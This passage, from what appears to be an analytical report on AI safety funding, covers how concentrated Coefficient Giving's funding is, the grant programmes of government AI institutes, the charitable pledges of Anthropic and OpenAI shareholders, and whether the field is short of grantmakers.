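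Epoch's funding has become more concentrated because its lead funder's giving has grown faster than that of other donors. Coefficient Giving supplied 86% of the listed donations in 2025 and has supplied 98% so far in 2026, even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given Epoch two grants this year. The main cause is the $68 million renewal. Epoch lists a payment of $22.7 million in October, almost exactly a third of that sum, so it looks like the first of three yearly instalments. The renewal will let Epoch roughly triple its capacity, and unless other donors also give far more, Coefficient Giving will be paying for nearly all of the extra work.

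Redwood Research's funding concentration is harder to measure because its public tax filings don't name donors. The filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* show contributions of $13.9 million in 2021, $12.0 million in 2022, $9.4 million in 2023 and less than $10,000 in 2024. Karnofsky, then a leader at Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's board until November 2023. This gave Open Philanthropy a close view of Redwood but made Redwood less independent of its funder.

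Coefficient Giving's new grant to Redwood, more than $70 million over two years, comes to at least $35 million a year. For Coefficient Giving to supply no more than half of Redwood's income, other sources would have to match that amount every year. Tallinn is paying less than $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round.

Redwood covered its costs in 2024 with almost no income because it had savings and spent only $2.9 million. It ended that year with $6.5 million in net assets, enough for more than two years at that rate of spending. If it now spends $35 million a year, the same reserve would last about ten weeks.

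## What government institutes add

The thirteen grantmakers that lead the field all give away private money. Governments now spend a good deal on AI safety too, but most of it pays their own staff, who test AI models and do research inside government. That gives safety researchers another place to work. Only government grants can make nonprofits like Redwood less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

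### What they spend, and on whom

| Body or programme | Money | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Mostly its own staff |
| Its Alignment Project | £27 million in the first round, including partners' money | Outside researchers |
| Its Challenge Fund | £5 million | Outside researchers |
| Its Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million at most | Outside researchers |
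| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million in all | Outside teams |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $11 million in 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 | Its own staff and research partners |

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's spending plans (2025) set aside £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain the institute's existing work. The £66 million, about $88 million, is more than any private grantmaker except Coefficient Giving gave for AI safety in 2025. A further £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the yearly budget to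 £100 million.

The institute's three grant schemes total at most £36 million, and partners supplied part of that. Even if the institute had paid the full amount from two years' budgets, grants would have been only 29% of its spending.

At the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, small teams design programmes and pay outsiders to do the research.

The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's budget to $28 million, with the extra money going to testing and joint research. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million. The US government has also funded outside safety research through the National Science Foundation, partly with Open Philanthropy's money.

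The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes help fund Britain's Alignment Project. The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator and supervises the companies that make general-purpose models.

Public grants barely change the concentration of funding. If the Alignment Project were a fourteenth grantmaker and paid out its whole first round (about $36 million) in 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 54% to 53%, and the concentration index from 0.33 to 0.32.

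### How the Alignment Project chooses

The Alignment Project is the public programme closest to what private AI safety grantmakers do. It opened on 30 July 2025 and gave researchers six weeks to apply. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, nonprofit or company, which ruled out independent researchers, whom private funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund have often supported. Most PhD students could take part only as collaborators.

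Research sponsors, experts working with the institute, then judged each proposal on five criteria:

- whether it fits the programme's research priorities
- whether the plan is realistic
- whether the idea is new
- whether anyone could use the results
- whether the team can deliver with the money it wants

An application had to pass all five. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage.

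Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a research sponsor for about a month to improve the proposal and budget. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The institute kept sponsors off the final panel so they couldn't argue for projects they had helped to write. Each funding partner could also score applications by its own criteria.

Sixty projects won funding, fewer than one in thirteen of the original applications but about six in ten of those shortlisted. Most applications were therefore rejected in the first stage, before the independent panel saw them. The process has more checks than Coefficient Giving's, but it still relies heavily on a small group's first impressions.

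Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months if the institute was paying, probably because a project that began in December would then end around the close of the financial year in March. At the webinar for applicants, somebody pointed out that starting a project within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit researchers.

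The Alignment Project's timetable allowed 14 to 16 weeks between opening the call and announcing decisions. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to make a grant to Resolution that was more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's whole first round.

### Partners from industry and philanthropy

The Alignment Project started with a little over £15 million and reached £27 million as more partners joined. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* names sixteen backers, including public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. Four are technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and several are philanthropic or venture funds. The list includes Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but not Coefficient Giving.

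OpenAI put in £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of what the later partners added. Some of the other contributions are in kind, such as the computing Amazon supplied. The UK government invited partners to offer research grants, computing or venture funding for start-ups.

Part of this public programme's funding comes from AI companies. The institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and both companies back its grant programme. Since each partner may score applications by its own criteria, a company could favour research that suits it. Nothing suggests that any company has done so, and a shared panel gives a company less control than it would have over its own grants. Still, METR turns down gifts from AI company employees to avoid this sort of question.

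Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may also combine public and company support. The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but the lab would rely on two suppliers for an important tool.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the American centre more money and to create a foundation for NIST. The foundation would pay for training and partnerships with industry. Foundations attached to government agencies usually accept private gifts, so this one could become another channel for donors with shares in AI companies.

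### Similar questions, more people

Any private grantmaker in the field would recognise the Alignment Project's research goals. They are to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when the systems try, which Redwood works on, and to build systems that don't try, which is Resolution's aim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also refers applicants to lists of research topics from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood.

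The programme's seven expert advisers also include familiar people such as Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris; Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board; and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero was one of the 60 winners. The advisers guide the programme's research direction, and the institute has said it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. But Bengio's two roles show how hard it is, even for a government, to find well-known experts who aren't also potential grantees.

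LawZero is working on an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This work is close to the centre of the existing AI safety field.

Other winners came from further outside the field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives affect what people do and reveal. They plan to apply this to AI, including to what a system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a trained model will be like. The programme seems to have broadened who works on alignment more than which questions they study. A count of how many of the 60 had already received private safety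 grants would be better evidence than three projects the institute picked as examples.

Systemic Safety Grants reached further outside the field's usual circle. They funded work on protecting infrastructure and other systems society relies on as AI spreads through them. Two British research funding bodies ran the selection, and more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then chose 20.

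A government found 150 reviewers for a small programme, which is some evidence against the claim that very few people can judge safety projects. But the programme gave seed grants for a broad subject, and someone who can judge a proposal about hospital software may not be able to judge one about deceptive AI systems. Charles He's point about malaria also applies, because 150 reviewers don't help much if they all defer to the same few experts.

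The Challenge Fund covers more practical dangers, such as cyber-attacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000, with a selection process much like the Alignment Project's. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund's total at £5 million.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* relies on a more distinctive idea, formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software or a control system does what its designers specified. ARIA is paying for tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write such proofs. Its eight newest projects, worth £22 million, range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

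Public programmes also leave a lot out. The Alignment Project won't pay for lobbying or for training people. Campaign groups like PauseAI and training programmes like MATS therefore still need private donors.

### What happens when the mandate changes

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, with quite different consequences. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

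The British institute shifted its focus towards crime and national security, but it launched the Alignment Project five months after changing its name. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million, on a narrow count, to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million (about $20 million) was therefore large for that part of the field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since grown so much that the comparison no longer holds.

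In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the American centre: spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them is about keeping AI systems under human control. The centre still tests models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, which safety researchers also care about, but an official whose first task is to speed up adoption has a reason to play down bad results.

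The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November its staff were reporting informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described the centre as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily make it independent of the White House.

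Public programmes can change course for reasons other than politics. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit to develop the machine learning side of Safeguarded AI, and paid for teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids, but then cancelled the award. It also dropped a planned second round of work on uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, and moved the money towards cybersecurity. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than it expected. In particular, it had hoped that companies might not make the most dangerous general-purpose systems openly available, but they did.

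Dropping the area may well have been the right decision, and ARIA let existing projects in it finish. For grantees, though, it was much like Good Ventures leaving a cause. A single funder changed its mind, and people who had planned around its money had to look elsewhere.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 Alignment Project winners, it said the next round would open in summer 2026. It has since closed applications and said a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grants.

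### Staff and paperwork

Berger told Smith that the government institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". The departure of Irving's group for Resolution fits that description. The British institute still has more than 100 technical staff, but the people who leave take with them what they learned from reading hundreds of proposals. Berger also expects regulators to one day hire some people trained through philanthropy.

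Grant rules also cause problems. The Alignment Project normally pays a month in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones, so a group must cover salaries before it gets the money. This is easy for a university but may be impossible for a new nonprofit with no savings. Organisations that count as businesses under British subsidy law can receive at most £315,000 in certain public grants over three years. If a researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

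These conditions protect taxpayers, and most of them suit a university with a finance department, but they make public grants a poor replacement for a main funder. An Alignment Project award at the usual maximum of £1 million would replace about two weeks of Redwood's new grant from Coefficient Giving.

### What private funders can't offer

A government institute's greatest advantage is its access to models. DSIT reports that the British institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the main companies developing them. Few private groups get comparable access, and a large grant doesn't buy it. The agreements are voluntary, so the companies could withdraw, but refusing a government's testers is more awkward than refusing a nonprofit's.

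Governments also have to explain their decisions in ways that foundations don't. Anyone can look up the British institute's planned budget to 2030, read the criteria for its grants and see who won. Outsiders can't yet do that with the OpenAI Foundation's safety grants. Voters can also remove the ministers in charge, which partly answers Reich's objection to philanthropy. But this protection depends on the government's openness, which can easily be lost, as the American centre's decision to stop publishing shows.

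Tax money also doesn't rise and fall with AI company shares the way many donors' fortunes do. If those shares crashed, the British institute would probably keep its core £60 million a year. That is about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in an average month of 2026.

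## How much AI company wealth will add, and who will direct it

Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI could bring AI safety far more money than any government has offered. Anthropic's founders and staff, a fund Anthropic is setting up, and the foundation that part-owns OpenAI together hold about $400 billion to $500 billion in stock meant for public benefit. If they spent $40 billion a year, a tenth of the lower figure, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $4 billion a year, more than twice what the thirteen leading grantmakers expect to give in 2026. But hardly any of this money has arrived, and most of its owners can take as long as they like to spend it.

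### How a share becomes a grant

Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock, which they earn in instalments by staying at the company, and it matches some of the stock they give to charity. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the match depends on when the employee joined. For staff who joined by 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for each one they donate, on up to half of their stock. For those who joined later, it adds one share for each one donated, on up to a quarter.

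Suppose two employees have 100,000 shares each and both donate as much as Anthropic will match. The one who joined in 2023 gives 50,000 and Anthropic adds 150,000. At the listing price of $83, the charity gets $16.6 million and the employee keeps shares worth about $4 million. The one who joined in 2025 gives 25,000 and Anthropic adds 25,000, so the charity gets about $4 million. The match therefore gives more influence over donations to early staff, who probably already own more stock and who came mostly from the AI safety community.

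Anthropic makes its matching gifts in non-voting Class N stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public, Class N shares generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, so a charity should have no special trouble selling them. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors showed a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

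About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the match, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That rate is high, but it doesn't show how much they have pledged.

An employee who wants the tax deduction now but wants to decide later where the money goes can put shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose money the donor can't take back but can pay out to charities at any time. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, such as Daffy. The payout may come twelve months later, twelve years later or never (Fortune, 2026). At the July discussion in Asterisk, Reich complained that the firms running the accounts earn fees on whatever stays in them, and that wealth advisers were marketing them to newly rich Anthropic staff. Aspiriant, a wealth management firm seeking Anthropic employees as clients, published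 *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide to taxes, selling restrictions and donation matching.

Americans hold more than $300 billion in donor-advised funds and pay out about a quarter of it each year. Berger, who thinks the rate is nearer 20%, doesn't see the accounts as one of philanthropy's bigger problems. But the average can hide many idle accounts. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a 2006 Treasury study of more than 106,000 accounts, which found a mean payout of 9.3% and a median of 0.6%. A quarter of the accounts paid nothing that year. The study is old, but Reich noted that the industry still doesn't publish payouts for individual accounts. A few enthusiastic donors may therefore make most of the early grants from Anthropic's staff.

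The lock-up, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell most of their shares, delays donations further. The Associated Press reported in November that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. The price may be quite different by then. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that the billions of shares still locked up could lower the stock price over the next year, and charities that sell donated shares immediately would add to the supply.

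### The founders' promise

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Together that is 1.68 billion shares, and 80% of them is 1.34 billion, worth $112 billion at $83 a share, or about $16 billion per founder.

Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by $1.3 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private valuation. When trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share, the pledge was worth about $150 billion. At a valuation of $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the end of the month,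 the pledge is worth about $75 billion.

The founders can also change their minds. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. A gift to a donor-advised fund is firmer because the donor has already given up the shares.

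Still, these founders have less reason than most to keep their stock. Entrepreneurs often hold shares to keep control, but Anthropic's founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. They could give away every share they have pledged without losing those votes.

### Anthropic's own fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of its shares, if stockholders approved. Faisal puts this at 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. After one such rise and contribution, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 50% more, so the fund would be worth 2.1 times as much.

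The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a charity, a form Anthropic chose so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Anthropic's board would have the final say, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of that board. Anthropic's examples of that giving are large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic lists safety research among the things it does inside the company. Unless that changes, outside safety groups probably shouldn't expect much from the fund, and those that refuse company money couldn't take it anyway.

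Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares, including those in the fund, will go to the public good. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledge for about 8%, which leaves around 7% for employees' gifts and the company's match. That 7% would be worth about $100 billion at the listing price. Because the 20% is rounded, the actual amount could be tens of billions of dollars higher or lower.

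### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest single pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued that stake at about $220 billion in May. Unlike Anthropic's employees, the Foundation is one organisation with its own staff, so there is little doubt about whose advice it will take.

The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little of its wealth so far, and the $1 billion it has pledged to give away by the end of 2026 is less than half a percent of its $220 billion in assets. AI Resilience is one of the three programmes on its website, along with life sciences and support for civil society. The funder bulletin's estimate of $250 million for resilience would be a quarter of this year's giving and about a tenth of a percent of the Foundation's assets, and not all of it is for AI safety. In September Paul Christiano,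 the alignment researcher who founded ARC, joined the Foundation's board, so someone who knows technical safety work well now has a say in its decisions.

The Foundation's legal status could matter more than anything it has announced. It is currently a public charity, which has no minimum payout. Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out about 5% a year. On $220 billion, that is $11 billion. If a quarter of that still went to resilience, the programme would spend $2.75 billion a year, one and a half times what all thirteen grantmakers together expect to give in 2026.

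Large foundations don't usually pay out much more than the minimum. According to figures from the research group FoundationMark in Fortune (2026), 17 of the 40 largest in the United States paid out less than 5% a year on average over five years. Reich raised the possibility that the OpenAI Foundation could meet this year's pledge by moving $1 billion into a donor-advised fund, where it might sit for years. Berger thought the Foundation would say it wasn't allowed to do that.

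### What the forecasts assume

Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, produced the forecast that almost everyone else now cites. Her essay, from May 2026, adds up three pools:

| Pool | Ransohoff's assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
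| Anthropic's employees | Gifts and company match, scaled up from an older estimate | $60 billion |

The total is $370 billion. If the owners want to spend 10% a year, that makes $37 billion, about 6% of everything Americans now give to charity. In her high case, the companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year because they are worried about the arrival of advanced AI, which comes to roughly $100 billion a year.

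The listing has tested two of her three assumptions. The founders own closer to 9% of Anthropic than 13%, but the company listed at $1.5 trillion instead of $900 billion, so their pledge is worth more than she expected. Her figure for employees also looks low if the 7% estimate is right. The three pools hold about $430 billion with Anthropic at its listing price and OpenAI at her valuation, or about $360 billion with Anthropic at $1 trillion, so her total is still a reasonable approximation.

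Berger told Asterisk's audience that he got about $400 billion and that spending 10% a year "is not a crazy assumption". But he stressed that both numbers were very uncertain because they depend on the prices of two volatile companies, and that the early years were the hardest to predict. *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a separate Forbes estimate that about $300 billion will enter philanthropy and $30 billion a year will come out. All three forecasts have donors spending a tenth of their assets each year, so they give little independent support to that figure.

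Ransohoff chose 10% a year because foundations typically pay out 5% to 9% and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Reich thinks this could be far too high, since rich Americans have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, even during earlier waves of philanthropy. But his rate seems to be a share of all their wealth, while hers is a share of money already set aside for giving. His figure is a better guide to whether pledges will turn into gifts than to how fast a foundation will spend.

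Other sceptics also doubt the pledges more than the calculations. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, written for the anti-poverty Mulago Foundation, Hughes-Smith (2026) wouldn't bet on the numbers given the record of the Giving Pledge, the promise by many billionaires to donate most of their wealth. The investor Peter Thiel says he has urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw and that most of those he has talked to regretted signing. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by an adviser who has heard such excitement every few years, predicts that the new wealth will be less transformative than people think. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* questions whether founders and employees will keep promises they made before the listing.

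Donors can give slowly without breaking a promise. Bridgespan's *Slow Philanthropy* lists family, faith and the form a person's wealth takes among the things that affect how much they give, and calls the difficulty of changing these habits humbling. Many of the new donors are also young, and their demanding jobs may leave them little time to choose charities.

One good reason to expect this group to be quicker is that many of them believe AI will transform the world within ten or twenty years. Money saved for later would come too late if the transformation goes badly, and there may be much less need for charity if it goes well. Reich, who doubts the forecasts on other grounds, accepts that people who took these beliefs seriously would spend much faster than 10%. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that he expects more urgency than in earlier waves, although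 he can think of few technology executives who have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Berger thinks donors who can spend money today should spend it faster, because the best opportunities may be gone once the new donors arrive. He gives this as part of the reason for Coefficient Giving's own growth, so some of its extra spending in 2026 is an early effect of the wealth at Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the money comes mostly from Good Ventures.

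### What the new donors want to fund

Nobody seems to have published a survey of which causes Anthropic's or OpenAI's employees intend to support, or whose advice they would take. One forum user's explanation is that people don't normally announce their donations a year or two ahead. Bettors on one prediction market site were wrong even about an easier question, the date of the listing. In December 2025 they put the median date at June 2027, seven months too late.

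Nobody has yet asked AI workers what they plan to fund, so the best evidence is what they have already funded, and some of that has nothing to do with AI. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, estimates that donors tied to the AI industry gave about $40 million to that cause in the first seven months of 2026. Much of the interest began when Bollard appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast in August 2025. Patel offered to match $250,000 in donations, and listeners claimed all of it in less than two days. Bollard and Patel then held dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, to talk with staff about factory farming.

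The US Treasury Secretary says at least one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes.

Charities that help poor countries are making their own case for the money. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals from the think tank's researchers, one of whom argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* calls it plausible that a tenth of such a sum, about $5 billion a year, will go to sub-Saharan Africa. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow and has arranged a supply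 of cheap mobile phones so that more people can receive payments. AI safety groups know the donors better, but they will be competing with charities that can use very large donations.

All this makes the AI safety share hard to guess. At the OpenAI Foundation, AI safety gets at most a quarter of this year's giving. Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to Smith, so AI safety is about half of its total. Employees with no tie to the field might give much less to AI safety, and some may feel they already work on it all day. A range of 5% to 30% seems reasonable for the whole pool.

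If donors spend 5% of $370 billion each year and 5% of that spending goes to AI safety, the field gets $0.9 billion a year. If they spend 10% and 30% of it goes to AI safety, the field gets $11 billion. A middle case, with 10% for both, gives $3.7 billion. These amounts are for a typical year once donors are giving steadily. The total for 2027 will probably be lower, since most employees can't give until spring and donors will need time to choose grants.

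### Who directs it

The leading grantmakers expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of it, or 54%. The table shows Coefficient Giving's share of a future total, assuming that all of them keep giving at their 2026 level and the new money is added to that.

| New AI safety money a year | Coefficient Giving directs none of it | Directs half | Directs four fifths |
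|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | 36% | 53% | 63% |
| $3.7 billion | 18% | 51% | 71% |
| $11 billion | 8% | 51% | 76% |

If half of the new money goes through Coefficient Giving, its share of the field's funding stays just over 50% whether the field gains $0.9 billion or $11 billion. If the field gains $3.7 billion, that share could be anywhere from 18% to 71%, depending on how much of the new money donors ask Coefficient Giving to direct. Its share rises if it directs more than 54% of the new money and falls if it directs less, so growth can reduce concentration only if new donors are less inclined to use Coefficient Giving than existing ones are.

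The new funders will almost certainly be independent of Coefficient Giving, at least on average, because of the OpenAI Foundation. It holds about $220 billion of the $370 billion, and Berger says it won't defer to Coefficient Giving. If every pool spent at the same rate and gave the same share to AI safety, only 41% of the new money would come from people at Anthropic, so Coefficient Giving couldn't direct four fifths of it even if all of them let it direct their giving.

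But the pools won't spend at the same rate. In the middle case the Foundation would give $2.2 billion a year to AI safety, nearly nine times its estimated total for 2026, but it might instead stay near $250 million for years. The next table shows both possibilities. In each, Anthropic's founders and employees give $1.5 billion a year, and whatever doesn't go through Coefficient Giving is spread among many small grantmakers. The figure in brackets is the concentration index, which was 0.54 in 2025 and is about 0.33 in 2026.

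| OpenAI Foundation's AI safety giving | Coefficient Giving directs none of the Anthropic money | Directs half | Directs all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to $2.2 billion | 19% (0.21) | 33% (0.28) | 47% (0.40) |
| Stays at $250 million | 30% (0.10) | 52% (0.28) | 75% (0.57) |

If the OpenAI Foundation spends slowly and Anthropic donors give through Coefficient Giving, the field could become more concentrated than it was in 2025, despite $1.5 billion from people who had hardly given before. If the Foundation spends quickly, it and Coefficient Giving would dominate. Even if Coefficient Giving then got none of the Anthropic money, the Foundation would be the largest funder and the concentration index would be 0.21, still above the merger guidelines' threshold of 0.18.

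Nobody, including Berger, knows which of these is closest. He told Smith that "we have basically no idea" how big Coefficient Giving will become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves. That is a good reason, though he also had an incentive to sound modest, since a funder that expected to control most of the money would put off some donors and alarm its critics.

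The dinners about farm animals suggest that a funder can influence donations it doesn't handle. Patel's campaign raised $2.3 million through FarmKind, a donation platform. None of the coverage suggests that Coefficient Giving handled that money, but its programme head had persuaded many of the donors. If something similar happens in AI safety, Coefficient Giving could influence grants that would count in these tables as somebody else's. Longview and other advisers could gain influence in the same way, and a donor with an account at Daffy can follow advice from any of them without telling anyone.

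For a while, Anthropic's seven founders will make the most important choices about where the new money goes. If they spend 10% of their pledge each year and give a tenth of that to AI safety, each of them will provide about $160 million a year. Any one of them would then be the fourth-largest funder in the field on the 2026 list. Together they would provide $1.1 billion a year, so an adviser whose advice all seven followed would direct more AI safety money than Coefficient Giving does now.

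## Whether money or grantmakers are scarce

Whoever advises Anthropic's founders will need people who can find and judge safety projects. Defenders of having a lead funder say that very few people can do this well. If they are right, extra money will achieve little until more people can judge projects well.

In March 2026, soon after he left Coefficient Giving, Julian Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers are included. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The later estimate of roughly 140 staff used a broader count.

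The thirteen leading grantmakers expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which averages $31 million per person across 60 people or $62 million across 30. That makes Muehlhauser's estimate of $30 million to over $100 million for a new hire's first year look reasonable. But a new hire who takes over a $30 million renewal from a busy colleague doesn't add $30 million to the field. The field gains only what the colleague does with the spare time. Muehlhauser thinks the gain is large, because when nobody has time to investigate a grant, the money usually "will just sit in an account for another year".

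80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that other funders also worry about finding enough staff, and it predicts that the field will need dozens more grantmakers. The guide discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and that the guide's author used to work there. Most of the people who say grantmakers are scarce have worked for Coefficient Giving or depend on its money. They are well placed to know, but they have also heard much the same account from the same colleagues.

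### Scott Alexander's question

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was one of the temporary evaluators listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, he pointed out that these evaluators may lack long experience in AI safety but still send millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He named five groups he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell.

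He argued that if this kind of judgement is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it without rare experts, and if it is hard, the fund is doing harm and he should stop supporting it. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving begged for grantmakers and these groups still lacked money.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving likes might still have a gap:

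- The group wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is harder to find.
- More money would do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of its grants.
- The group has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- The group is waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has had time to consider.

Only the last two reasons are shortages of grantmakers. The wish for other funders comes from the concentration of funding, so more staff at Coefficient Giving wouldn't satisfy it. The remaining reason concerns how high a funder sets its standard.

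The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS, a total of $2.75 million. Alexander wanted $40 million for the same four. Temporary evaluators have shown that they can pick groups to receive several hundred thousand dollars, often groups that Coefficient Giving had already vetted, but not that they can decide which groups should triple in size.

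Alexander's own grants programme shows that the capacity to evaluate applications does run short. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. Alexander told the unsuccessful applicants that many had great ideas, but that he couldn't evaluate some of them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

Muehlhauser's better answer was that the two funders do different work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while his new hires would probably spend most of their time recruiting founders for projects that nobody has proposed. If so, the case for hiring them depends on whether recruiting founders works.

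Aaron Scher raised this in July. He set out four situations a field can be in, and what grantmakers should do in each:

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | Rank the applicants, which takes only a few people | Fund most of them, with enough staff to avoid harmful projects |
| Few strong applicants | Do safety work themselves, or raise funds | Unclear: create new projects, or leave to do safety work |

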